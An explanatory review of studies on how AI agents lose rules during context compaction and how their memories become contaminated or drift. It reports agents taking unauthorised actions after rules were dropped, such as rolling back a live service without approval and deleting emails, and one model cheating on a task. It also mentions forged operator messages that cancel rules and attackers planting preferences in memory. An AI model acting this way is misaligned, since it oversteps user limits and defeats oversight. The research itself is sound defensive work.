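Losing a rule does harm only if the agent would break the rule without it being stated. *Governance Decay* tests this. In each run, the agent received a policy in conversation, then routine work, then a request the policy forbade. Five of the nine policies were arbitrary company rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the firm or never spending more than $100. The other four covered things models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A program checked the agent's final action, so scoring required no judgement.

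When the policy was fully visible, none of the seven models broke it in any run. The table shows the results when the model had never seen the policy, and when it had seen the policy but the harness had then compacted the history. Each figure covers 27 runs.

| Model | Broke the rule, never given it | Broke the rule after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
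| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek did worse after compaction than when it was never given the rule, but the gap is six runs out of 27 and could be chance. The difference between kinds of rule is clearer, as violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the four rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway. The models had already learned the general norms in training, but a firm's spending limit was only in the context.

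The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. DeepSeek broke the company rules in 93% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 13% when it worked from GLM's. GLM broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. GLM's clean record in the table is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves once a summary has dropped a rule. That record also depended on the harness, since GLM broke the rules in 70% of 20 runs with the summarising component of LangMem, a widely used software library.

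These rates come from harsh conditions. The experiment limited summaries to 15 words, and raising the limit to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Compacting the history four times raised violations to 78%. The final request was always explicitly for the forbidden action, so an agent that had lost the rule would break it by following the request.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of compaction from the effect of losing rules. The agents did simulated office and technical jobs in which an unauthorised shortcut became available partway through, while a permitted route stayed open. In one job, the agent had to prepare to return a live service to an earlier version and wait for the release owner's approval. The researchers compared three versions of the agent's context, using five models and 100 runs for each version.

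| What the agent had in its context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the rules | 0% |
| A summary that omitted the rules | 87% |

The agent rolled back to the earlier version in all 25 runs of that job when the summary left out the need for approval, and in none when the summary kept it. Shortening the history did no harm in itself, at least over these fairly short tasks.

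The 87% comes from the four jobs with the highest violation rates, and Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so it is not an estimate of how often compaction leads to trouble. Across all ten jobs in that part of the study, 62% of runs without the rules ended in an unauthorised action, and the lowest rate for any one job was 20%.

The harm is harder to detect in real use. Salle and colleagues tracked whether the agent broke any of the 269 constraints after the compaction. Half of the constraints that the summary dropped never became relevant again. Among all the constraints that did, the agent broke 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Agents in the program-rebuilding task also broke dropped rules more often, after 0.6% of the cases in which a summary dropped the rule and 0.3% of those in which it kept the rule. Either difference could be due to chance. Opus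 4.6 cheated in 12 runs of that task, and in 10 of them it cheated before its first compaction, so a lost rule cannot have been the reason in those runs.

The laboratory studies and the real sessions are compatible. Both *Governance Decay* and Ying's team made a forbidden action available soon after the rule disappeared. In most coding sessions, the agent either gets no such opportunity or would have done the right thing without instructions. The danger is greatest when the rule forbids something the task encourages, as it does for an agent with a delete tool and an overfull inbox.

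### Remedies and what they cost

Users can make a rule more likely to survive compaction without changing the software. Writing "This is an important constraint" in front of a rule raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% in CONPACT's tool-using sessions with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt. Repeating a rule also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. Restating it after compaction cut the inbox deletions from 30 sessions to 13, but the user has to know when compaction happens, and people use agents partly to avoid watching the work.

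A harness developer can ask the summariser more firmly to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling it to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses, and on the chats retention rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. The sentence is easy to add, but most of the rules were still lost. Compacting earlier, while the history is short, keeps more rules each time, but it also means more compactions over a long job, each of which could lose something. The researchers did not measure which effect is larger.

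Another option is a better summariser, though it would probably be expensive. The swaps between DeepSeek and GLM show how much the choice of summariser can matter. Salle and colleagues tried the cheaper approach of having a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries. Opus 4.6 scored about as well as before on reproducing research, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The researchers also had the harness save the full history to a file and tell the agent where to find it, but scores did not improve. A saved history is unlikely to help an agent recover a lost rule either, because an agent that does not know a rule is missing has no reason to search for it.

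More effective remedies keep the rule away from the summariser. *Governance Decay* proposes constraint pinning, in which the harness stores the rules in a protected block and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. Violations returned to 0% for all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of a set of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the firm, compared with 90% when the policy was only in the context. Pinning works only for rules that the harness can identify and quote. A forged operator message cancelling the rules also defeated pinning in 17% of runs, or 10% with a label stating that nothing in the conversation could override them.

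In the same study, putting the policy in the system message worked equally well. The system message is a block of standing instructions that many harnesses don't compact. But whoever sets up the agent has to write the rule there beforehand, so this doesn't help with rules the user thinks of while the agent is running.

To catch those, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing rule into a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The small model caught between 90% and 95% of the rules. In a two-choice test, where guessing would score 50%, the agent's compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The method requires running a second model alongside the first, which took up to 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens of chat and almost no time when the user had sent a single message. The small model missed 12% of the rules about actions,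 more than of any other kind, and those are the rules that protect an inbox. A list like this could also turn a one-off request into a standing rule, as happened with Hartmann's payment term, so the researchers told the model to discard doubtful cases.

The 0% for pinning and the 13 sessions for restating probably differ because of how the tests were set up, since both methods put the exact rule beside the summary. In *Governance Decay*, the agent made one decision soon after compaction. In the inbox, the agent worked through hundreds of emails from a summary that might already describe the job as deleting them, and the user restated the rule only once. Models can also stop following a rule as the context grows, even when the rule is still in view. Pinning keeps the rule from going missing, but nobody has shown that it works over a long job.

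A rule that the agent cannot break does not depend on its memory. Ying and colleagues also ran 300 trials in which the rules were missing but the unauthorised action was unavailable, and no violations occurred, as the design guaranteed. A harness can enforce such a rule by refusing to run a delete command until the user approves it. The drawback is that each request interrupts the user, and the agent sits idle until someone answers. Yue would have had to approve each batch of deletions herself, which is what she had asked for.

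## False facts written into memory

Compaction harms an agent mainly by omitting information, but persistent memory can also introduce false facts. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the term "memory contamination" for cases where a model misreads or invents a detail while taking notes, then treats the note as established fact in later steps.

### One false entry, step by step

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a typical error among memories that a model wrote from long conversations. A speaker called Tim mentioned that he was learning the violin. Elsewhere, someone asked how long he had been playing the piano again, and he answered about four months. The model wrote that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months.

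The signs of doubt disappear at this first step, extraction. Mem0's *memory evaluation* describes one widely used memory system in which a model goes through the conversation once, after the agent has replied, and adds short facts to the store. The conversation made clear that the four months belonged to an answer about the piano, but the entry did not. Plans lose their uncertainty in the same way. In another of Liu and Zhao's examples, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was actively building one. At extraction, 12% of Qwen's memories and 16% of Gemma's already misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. Both shares were far higher after further rounds of rewriting, which the next section covers.

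Once stored, a false entry looks like any other. Many memory systems decide what to keep by novelty, recency or likely usefulness, and Zhang and Li point out that a wrong graduation year scores as well on all of these as the right one. Even contrary evidence may not remove the entry. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes placed it in a bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room, but the substance stayed in the notes through several more updates while the agent kept observing an empty pot.

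The system retrieves entries that resemble the question, and the false entry about Tim's violin closely matches a question about that violin. *RaMem* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that a fragment retrieved this way can serve as evidence without its original context.

The model then generally treats what it retrieves as true. Liu and Zhao gave three models the same context with one entry either correct or distorted, and asked about the detail that had been varied. The distorted entry raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. They chose questions that the distortion would affect, so the result measures how much the models rely on memory, not how often a false entry does harm. *SIRIN* (2026) describes a tool that compares each part of an answer with the retrieved memories and retries if they conflict. This catches answers that misread the memories, but not answers that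 accurately repeat a false one.

Finally, the agent may write its own answer into memory. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, using 190 questions and four memory systems. They planted an answer that belonged to a different question, had the system retrieve it six times, and then added the correct answer. Retrieval alone did not make the planted answer more prominent. When the system also wrote a reworded copy after each retrieval, the copies took up far more of the search results in all four systems, and the planted answer came back even after the correction. The copies still crowded the results 30 queries later, although the system had written nothing more.

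The researchers forced a copy after every retrieval, so their results show the effect of copying but not how often agents copy on their own. They also tested a remedy that grouped all copies of a claim into one retrieval result, excluded claims that a verified correction had replaced, and required answers to agree with the verified evidence. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the remedy raised accuracy from 83% to 92%. It requires a record of which entry each copy came from.

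### True pieces, unsupported whole

Liu and Zhao also measured how common entries like Tim's are. Their audit, DERIVAUDIT, covered 400 unedited memories from two sets of long conversations. They split each memory into its claims and the links between them, all of which had to hold. For "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the history must show the move, the new job, and that the job caused the move. Two instances of a model judged each part separately, and a third settled disagreements. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 96% of them.

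The passages cited by the note-taking model did not fully support 42.5% of the memories in one set and 51% in the other. The auditors searched the earlier conversation for more evidence and found support for about 60% of these, which left 17% and 21% of all memories unsupported. The search could have missed some evidence, and few of the unsupported memories contradicted the conversation outright. Most went further than the evidence, as with the sports academy. Even if some of these overstatements are harmless, about one in five is high compared with the hypothetical 2% error rate for the supplier agent in the earlier arithmetic.

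A system could ask a model to check each memory before storing it. Liu and Zhao tried this on the 391 memories with a settled label, 78 of which were unsupported. The table shows the share of those 78 that each model approved.

| Checking model | Saw only the cited passages | Saw more of the history | Saw more of the history and a list of the claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
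| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

More history did help the checkers keep valid memories whose citations were incomplete. But two of the three also admitted more unsupported ones.

The likely reason is that true pieces make a false combination look right. Liu and Zhao built matched test cases in which the history contained the separate facts but not the link between them. When those facts were scattered across the conversation, Qwen caught only about one in ten of the false combinations. It accepted between 65% and 88% of them, depending on the form of the check. When they replaced the true pieces with irrelevant passages of the same length, it accepted 10% at most. Tim's entry is hard to catch because he really is learning the violin and did answer "four months".

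A strict rule against combining passages would reject many valid memories. In one set, 25 of the 107 memories supported by their citations relied on several passages together. Asking for more thorough checking can also backfire. When the researchers added four more true claims to the list, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

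### Rejecting weakly supported facts

Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate is a check of this kind. A model compares the candidate fact with its source and gives a score from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It does this five times, and ConsistencyGate stores the fact only if the average score is at least 0.7. If the source gives 2012 as the year Alice graduated, an entry that gives 2015 should score close to 0.

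To test the gate, the researchers planted errors in three datasets so they would know which facts were false. MemContam has 2,000 facts from short, clear texts such as a recipe and a spacecraft log. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 true facts from ten long conversations, each paired with a copy in which one detail is different, such as Germany in place of Sweden. MSC-Contam pairs 41 facts that speakers gave about themselves with copies altered in the same way. Half of the candidate facts in each dataset are false, so a system that stores everything ends up with 50% false entries.

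| Model | False entries, MemContam | False entries, LoCoMo-Contam | False entries, MSC-Contam | True facts kept, LoCoMo-Contam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 58% |
| Gemma4-31B | 3.4% | 18.9% | 26.9% | 60% |
| Llama4-Scout-17B | 14.0% | 29.7% | 40.0% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 19.0% | 32.1% | 68% |

Zhang and Li treat the MemContam results as an upper limit because its texts are unambiguous, so the conversations are a better guide. By the reported rates, the gate with Qwen stored about 15 of the 50 false facts in LoCoMo-Contam and rejected 21 of the 50 true ones. The checking prompt requires explicit support, but people in conversation often imply a fact or spread it over several turns. In MSC-Contam, where the speakers state facts outright, the gate kept 93% of the true facts but also more than half of the false ones.

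Even these results may overstate how well the gate works. Before the conversation tests, the researchers put the true facts into memory, which the gate searched for support. It could therefore compare "Germany" with a "Sweden" that was already there. In ordinary use, a misreading often reaches the gate before the true fact does, when nothing in memory contradicts it. Because the true facts were already in memory, the conversation tests also could not show whether the gate improved the agent's answers. The gate did improve answers on MemContam, where it raised the quality score from 0.47 to 0.84 out of 1.

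Repeated sampling, the gate's distinctive feature, contributed little. On MemContam, increasing the number of queries from one to ten improved the accuracy of what the gate stored by at most two points.

Zhang and Li also followed the store over 100 turns of MemContam. With the gate, the false share fell below 3% by turn 90 and answer quality rose to 0.88. Without it, answer quality levelled off at 0.45 and the false share stayed at 50% throughout, which is the pattern of independent errors. The false share could hardly have changed, since the researchers supplied false facts at a fixed rate and no stored entry gave rise to another. These measurements therefore do not show the cascade of compounding errors that Zhang and Li describe. Li and colleagues' copying experiment comes closer to compounding, because its new entries descended from an old one.

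### Training the model that takes the notes

In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried to make the note-taking model itself more reliable. During training, the model drafted eight versions of each memory update, and a second model scored each draft on whether it captured the new information, left valid entries intact and added nothing unsupported. The researchers trained the note-taking model to favour the best draft over the worst. The table shows the three kinds of error they counted, with examples from other systems.

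| Error | Example | Updates with this error, TRUSTMEM | Reduction against the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Notes on a band leave out its split and reunions | 8.08% | 40.1% |
| Corruption | Voltaire moves from the 18th century to the 17th | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Hallucination | Notes on a cactus genus gain a claim about a railway president | 0.01% | 50.0% |

The percentages in the last column are hard to interpret without the rates. Hallucinations halved, from about 0.02% of updates to 0.01%. The cut in omissions was smaller in percentage terms, but it removed an error from roughly one update in 19. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also looked for the same three faults that the training had penalised.

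These hallucination rates are far below Liu and Zhao's one in five, but the two teams measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted major errors per update, in material that included encyclopedia passages and lists of labelled commands. Liu and Zhao counted any memory that went beyond what a conversation supported, such as "learning the violin for about four months", which a judge looking for invented facts might well accept.

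HaluMem, a separate benchmark, gives a more independent comparison. It includes conversations that change something already in memory. Three commercial systems, Mem0, Zep and Supermemory, missed between 52% and 82% of these changes but recorded a wrong one in only about 1% of cases or fewer. TRUSTMEM missed 49%. Missed updates are thus much more common than false ones, and they leave outdated facts in memory, which a later section covers. When answering questions, though, the three commercial systems gave false information 19% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% for TRUSTMEM.

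### Preferences that harden into rules

A memory can be accurate and still mislead if the agent applies it too widely. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes to skim novels. The agent remembers this, and when the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses the "quick" validation setting over the "comprehensive" one, although the user didn't ask for a quick check.

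The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios, in which the memories concerned private life and the tasks were professional. They ran eight models with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a trait such as thrift or impatience, then counted how many important settings got worse compared with the run without memories. For GPT-5.4, 50% of the settings got worse with the memories that showed a trait and 7% with the neutral ones, so the memories' content accounted for 43 percentage points. Across the eight models, the memories that showed a trait worsened between 38% and 83% of the settings, and the neutral ones between 5% and 12%.

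In these runs the models received each memory in full, including its private setting. The problem persisted when the researchers let Mem0 and two other memory systems decide what to store. These systems often dropped the setting and kept the preference as a general directive, so the model could no longer tell that it was about novels. Tests on Llama-3.3-70B suggest that the model processes such memories much like explicit orders. The memories shifted its internal state in the same direction as an explicit order to cut corners, and when the researchers reversed the shift, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 cases.

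These are worst-case figures. An automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the memories often shared words with the settings. When the researchers moved each set of memories to a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The researchers did not estimate how often this happens to real users. They scanned 6,062 publicly available tools and flagged 608 with settings that looked vulnerable, such as whether a code repository is private or public. In a sample, they induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. An attacker who can write to an agent's memory could plant such preferences without giving any explicit instruction.

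Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of spoiled settings from 50% to 33%. A small model that filtered memories before they reached the agent removed every slanted memory, but in these scenarios private life and work never overlapped. The researchers then tested the filter on 50 cases where relevance had to be inferred. For example, a user's admiration for the philosopher Peter Singer matters for planning meals because it implies a vegetarian diet. In these cases, the filter discarded 39% of the memories that the agent needed.

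## Agents that rewrite their own lessons

Besides the facts and preferences described in the last section, agents store lessons about how to do their work, such as which details to check before buying something. Many memory systems have the model rewrite these lessons as new experience comes in, condensing records of many past attempts into a few general rules. Engineers call this consolidation. If done well, it would let an agent improve with practice and use later experience to correct early mistakes without changing its weights, but it can also turn a mistake into a rule that the agent then follows.

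### The same experience, delivered in two ways

The main experiments in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave the model correct solutions or records of successful attempts, so bad examples could not explain a bad lesson. The researchers compared two ways of delivering the records. In one-pass consolidation, the model read all the records at once and wrote a single set of lessons. In streamed consolidation, it received the same records in small batches and updated its lessons after each one, as an agent must if it learns while it works. The researchers then tested a model with the lessons in its context.

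The researchers used several text simulations, including ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (an online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description). They also built their own test, ARC-AGI Stream, from coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows several pairs of grids, and the model must write a program that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The puzzles belong to six families, each with its own rule, such as changing only the largest object or keeping only what lies inside a frame, so the researchers knew which puzzles shared a rule.

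More experience often made the lessons worse. On WebShop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons drawn from 8 examples, but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same as an agent with no memory. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below the score of an agent with no memory. On ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with lessons updated as records streamed in than with lessons written in one pass over the same records.

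The starkest result came from 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The researchers passed these puzzles and their correct solutions through consolidation ten times. GPT-5.4 then solved only 10 of the 19 (53%) with the resulting lessons in view, compared with 18 with lessons from a single pass. Zhang and colleagues report a 54% failure rate in the abstract, but 54% accuracy and a 46% failure rate in the body. The count of 10 out of 19 supports the figures in the body.

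The fall from 100% also overstates the damage. The researchers chose these puzzles because the model had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next try. They therefore repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. It averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten passes, so the lessons lowered its score by 20 points rather than 47. Ten runs on the original 19 puzzles also narrowed the gap between the two methods. One-pass lessons averaged 70%, well below the earlier 18 out of 19, and streamed lessons averaged 56%.

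After one pass, the lessons had already made GPT-5.4 better at some puzzles and unable to solve others, but an operator who watched only the average would have noticed almost nothing. Without memory, the model solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs. After one pass, it failed 11 of them in all ten runs, even though a model that solves a puzzle half the time should fail it ten times in a row less than 0.1% of the time. Since the average hardly moved, the model must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time (55.1 × 33 / 22).

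The researchers also tried stronger agents with more control over their memory. They ran four models in a general coding harness at the highest reasoning setting and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. They tested each model on 50 puzzles as the stream went on.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
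| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. In a caption, Zhang and colleagues write that every model falls to or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above it. Comparing the final score with the best one also exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its no-memory score. The 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too large to dismiss as luck. The same caution applies to the researchers' test of seven published memory systems, each of which declined from its peak in at least one setting. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the falls ranged from 4 to 50 points.

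Context rot does not explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost less than four points. Starting a fresh session would not help, because it would load the same bad lessons.

### How good experience becomes a bad lesson

Zhang and colleagues identify three faults in how models consolidate experiences into lessons. A model may group experiences that do not belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, or fit a lesson too closely to a few examples.

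The 19 puzzles show the effect of wrong grouping. They came from all six families, but after ten passes in one run, GPT-5.4 had reduced its memory to a single entry with instructions to find the frame, erase it and everything outside it, then hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then gave it a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. With this entry, the model wrote a program that looked for a frame and produced an empty grid. Without memory, it solved the puzzle in eight lines of code.

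The model could tell the families apart. When it was allowed to keep raw examples, it eventually held some from all six, but this took 71 updates and 568 examples. When the researchers forced it to consolidate every eight new examples into general lessons, it often merged puzzles from different families.

Lessons lose the conditions under which they apply through repeated rewriting. In one ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4 wrote ten entries from 768 successful attempts, and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, updated them 200 times. After 20 updates, the entries still included the advice that cooling and cleaning are simpler than heating, because the agent can do both while holding the object. After the last update, that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 entries included an instruction to light the target with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the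 tasks with the original entries, 22 with the final ones and 19 with none. GPT-5-nano's weakness probably explains part of this decline.

Rewriting can also remove the detail that makes a lesson usable. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times on a single puzzle that asked it to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader would have to guess what to measure.

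A lesson recorded without the conditions under which it applies can interfere with other tasks. Over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a model that merged all its lessons into one store ended 203 points behind a model that wrote fresh lessons for each task. A language model rated the entries, and by its ratings the merged store gained over-general lessons about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast.

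Overfitting happens when the agent sees too little variety. A model repeatedly given puzzles from one family still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. ACE, a system that keeps a list of short lessons, stored advice to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although the same type of task can require putting an object on a countertop, on a shelf or in the fridge.

To find out which part of streaming lowered accuracy, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update. They gave it the puzzles one at a time and measured its accuracy after 400 updates.

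| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| See existing lessons but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See existing lessons, add and delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing existing ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, the model scored 38.6%, so the lessons it could rewrite were worth less than five points and the records 38.

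Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the results in their table are mixed. Unless the model could also delete lessons, banning edits gained 7 points, about as much as the score varied between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. When the model updated its memory after every puzzle, reading its earlier lessons seems to have done more harm than editing them. Errors compound this way because each flawed lesson influences the next. With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the old lessons didn't help. The model couldn't see what it had already written and added so many entries that they exceeded the context window.

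### Why keeping the records helped

The records in the last row of the table were earlier puzzles with their correct solutions, which the model read as worked examples. A record keeps the details that a lesson omits, so the model can decide which ones matter for each new task. In the supplier case, Hartmann's invoice shows that the 60 days applied to one order, a detail missing from the rule the agent derived from it.

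Records also beat lessons on ALFWorld. Over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks with no memory, between 57% and 75% with lessons from three consolidation systems, and 91% with all the records in its context. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's lessons, 68% without memory and 66% with all the records.

For AppWorld, the full logs were too long, so a model wrote a prose summary of each attempt to use as the "record". These records differed from the lessons mainly because the model summarized each attempt separately and never merged or rewrote the summaries.

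The researchers also let agents choose whether to keep a puzzle as a raw example, delete it or consolidate it. The agents filled the space for raw examples and wrote few lessons. According to the abstract, they were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. The examples probably mattered more than the freedom to choose. Agents that could not write lessons did as well or better, and accuracy fell back to the no-memory level when the researchers removed the raw examples and left only the lessons.

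Consolidating less often also reduced the damage. The model scored 59% at the end of the stream when it had to update its lessons after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43% when it updated them after every puzzle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some consolidation may be unavoidable, because an agent's records grow without limit and eventually exceed its context window.

### Errors that return after deletion

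Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A faulty rule steers the agent's actions, the harness records those actions, and the model later draws a new rule with the same fault from the records. Suppose the clerk deletes the supplier agent's rule that suppliers of a certain size accept 60-day payment terms. The payment log still shows several such suppliers paid after 60 days, so an agent reviewing it may infer the rule again.

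The researchers split the risk in a single update into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the records the model draws on include work done with a faulty lesson in view. Given such records, α is the chance that the new lesson is also faulty, and η is the chance that the system then stores it. The chance of the whole sequence is

q × α × η

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the formula gives 18%. Excluding suspect records lowers q, and checking lessons before storage can lower η. Deleting the old lesson, however, does not remove the records already made under it. The formula covers one update and does not imply that errors multiply.

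The evidence that this cycle happens in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from work that used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make harmless lessons look harmful. The researchers also give no group sizes, did not recheck the totals against the original logs, and claim only an association.

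Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores records of attempts and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records, then reads them directly, extracts patterns of action from the successes, draws up a plan from the successes, or writes warnings based on the failures. When the task ends, it discards any guidance it wrote.

To choose among the four, a program looks up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

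score = average past result − cost of an extra model call + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of similar tasks and n is the number in which the agent used that option. The average gives more weight to recent and closely similar tasks, and the last term raises the score of options the agent has seldom tried. In the researchers' constructed example, N is 10, and writing warnings had an average success rate of 85% over two tries. With a cost of 0.20, its score was 0.85 − 0.20 + 0.54 = 1.19, so the program chose it over reading the records directly, which scored 0.64.

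Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three freely downloadable models. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and was then tested on separate tasks. Across the nine combinations of benchmark and model, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that kept only records, 49.0% for one that kept only lessons and 49.3% for one that kept both. Adding lessons to the records therefore made the agent worse on average, and in seven of the nine combinations.

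The most direct test changed only whether the agent stored its guidance for later tasks or threw it away.

| Model and task | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance helped every time, and it helped the weaker model most. Its advantage over keeping only records is less certain, because it depended on how quickly the program discounted old results. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, Anti-Persistence scored 54.0% at the default setting and between 44.7% and 48.7% at the three other settings the researchers tried, while the agent that kept only records scored 50.7%. The method also saved few model calls, averaging about 9.3 per task against 9.5 for the agent with only records. The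 researchers note that it does not fully break the cycle, because the discarded guidance still shapes the records that the agent keeps.

### When outside feedback helps

Researchers disagreed about self-correction before agents had long-term memories. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent writes a reflection on its attempts and keeps it for later ones, in the hope of learning from its failures. But Huang and colleagues, whom *KEEPER* cites, found that revising an answer without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning. Outside feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as a test result, a correct answer or the response of a simulated shop.

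Wang and colleagues tested Reflexion with newer models. It beat an agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, averaging about 53% to that agent's 41%. ExpeL, which turns experience into general rules for use across tasks, did worse than no memory in three of the nine. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, it completed 7% of tasks, compared with 29% for the agent without memory. Both methods learn from whether attempts succeeded, so ExpeL's results show that knowing the outcome is not enough to keep an agent's lessons sound.

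One reason is that an agent cannot tell from a failed attempt which of its lessons was at fault. In one run, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts and their wrong outputs, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Instead, it mistook a recurring fragment of the failed code for a deliberate technique. By the end of the run, two of its five lessons described a type of puzzle that did not exist.

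Scoring the lessons can fail too. ExpeL keeps a vote count for each rule, and in one ALFWorld run the top rule reached 99. The system kept the votes each time it rewrote the rule, even though the rule expressed three different ideas over time. It began as specific advice on how to examine one object with another and ended as a recommendation to favour actions that advance the current goal. Most of the votes were for earlier versions, but they still made the rule look like the most trusted one in memory.

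AutoRefine bases each lesson's score on how often the agent succeeds when that lesson is in its prompt. It regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the lessons it has used often enough to judge. Wang and colleagues' version did better than plain stored lessons in two of the nine combinations, the same in one and worse in six. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the deletions may not have caused the worse results.

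An agent's observations are outside feedback too, but they do not always correct its notes. *KEEPER* uses "self-consistency bias" to mean the survival of a false claim that a model inherits from its previous notes, such as the claim that the empty pot held an unknown substance. That claim eventually became vague and then disappeared from the notes, but the agent never explicitly corrected it. The agent corrected its false belief about which room it was in, but later got the room wrong again. A reviewer who saw the right room in one version of the notes, or no mention of the pot in a later one, could easily conclude that the agent had fixed the problem.

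The researchers picked out this single run afterwards, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. They also trained small models to predict a signal related to reward while writing notes, which raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 92.5% to 95.5%. The same model wrote the notes and chose the actions, so the gain could have come from better actions rather than more accurate notes.

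Outside evidence did help when the model used it to check a lesson before applying it. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic tool to search for better prompts for a model whose lessons had already deteriorated, and accuracy rose from 48% to 66%. The best prompt told the model to treat a stored strategy as a tentative hint, to first work out the rule from the puzzle's examples, which its memory could not distort, and to ignore the strategy if it conflicted with that rule.

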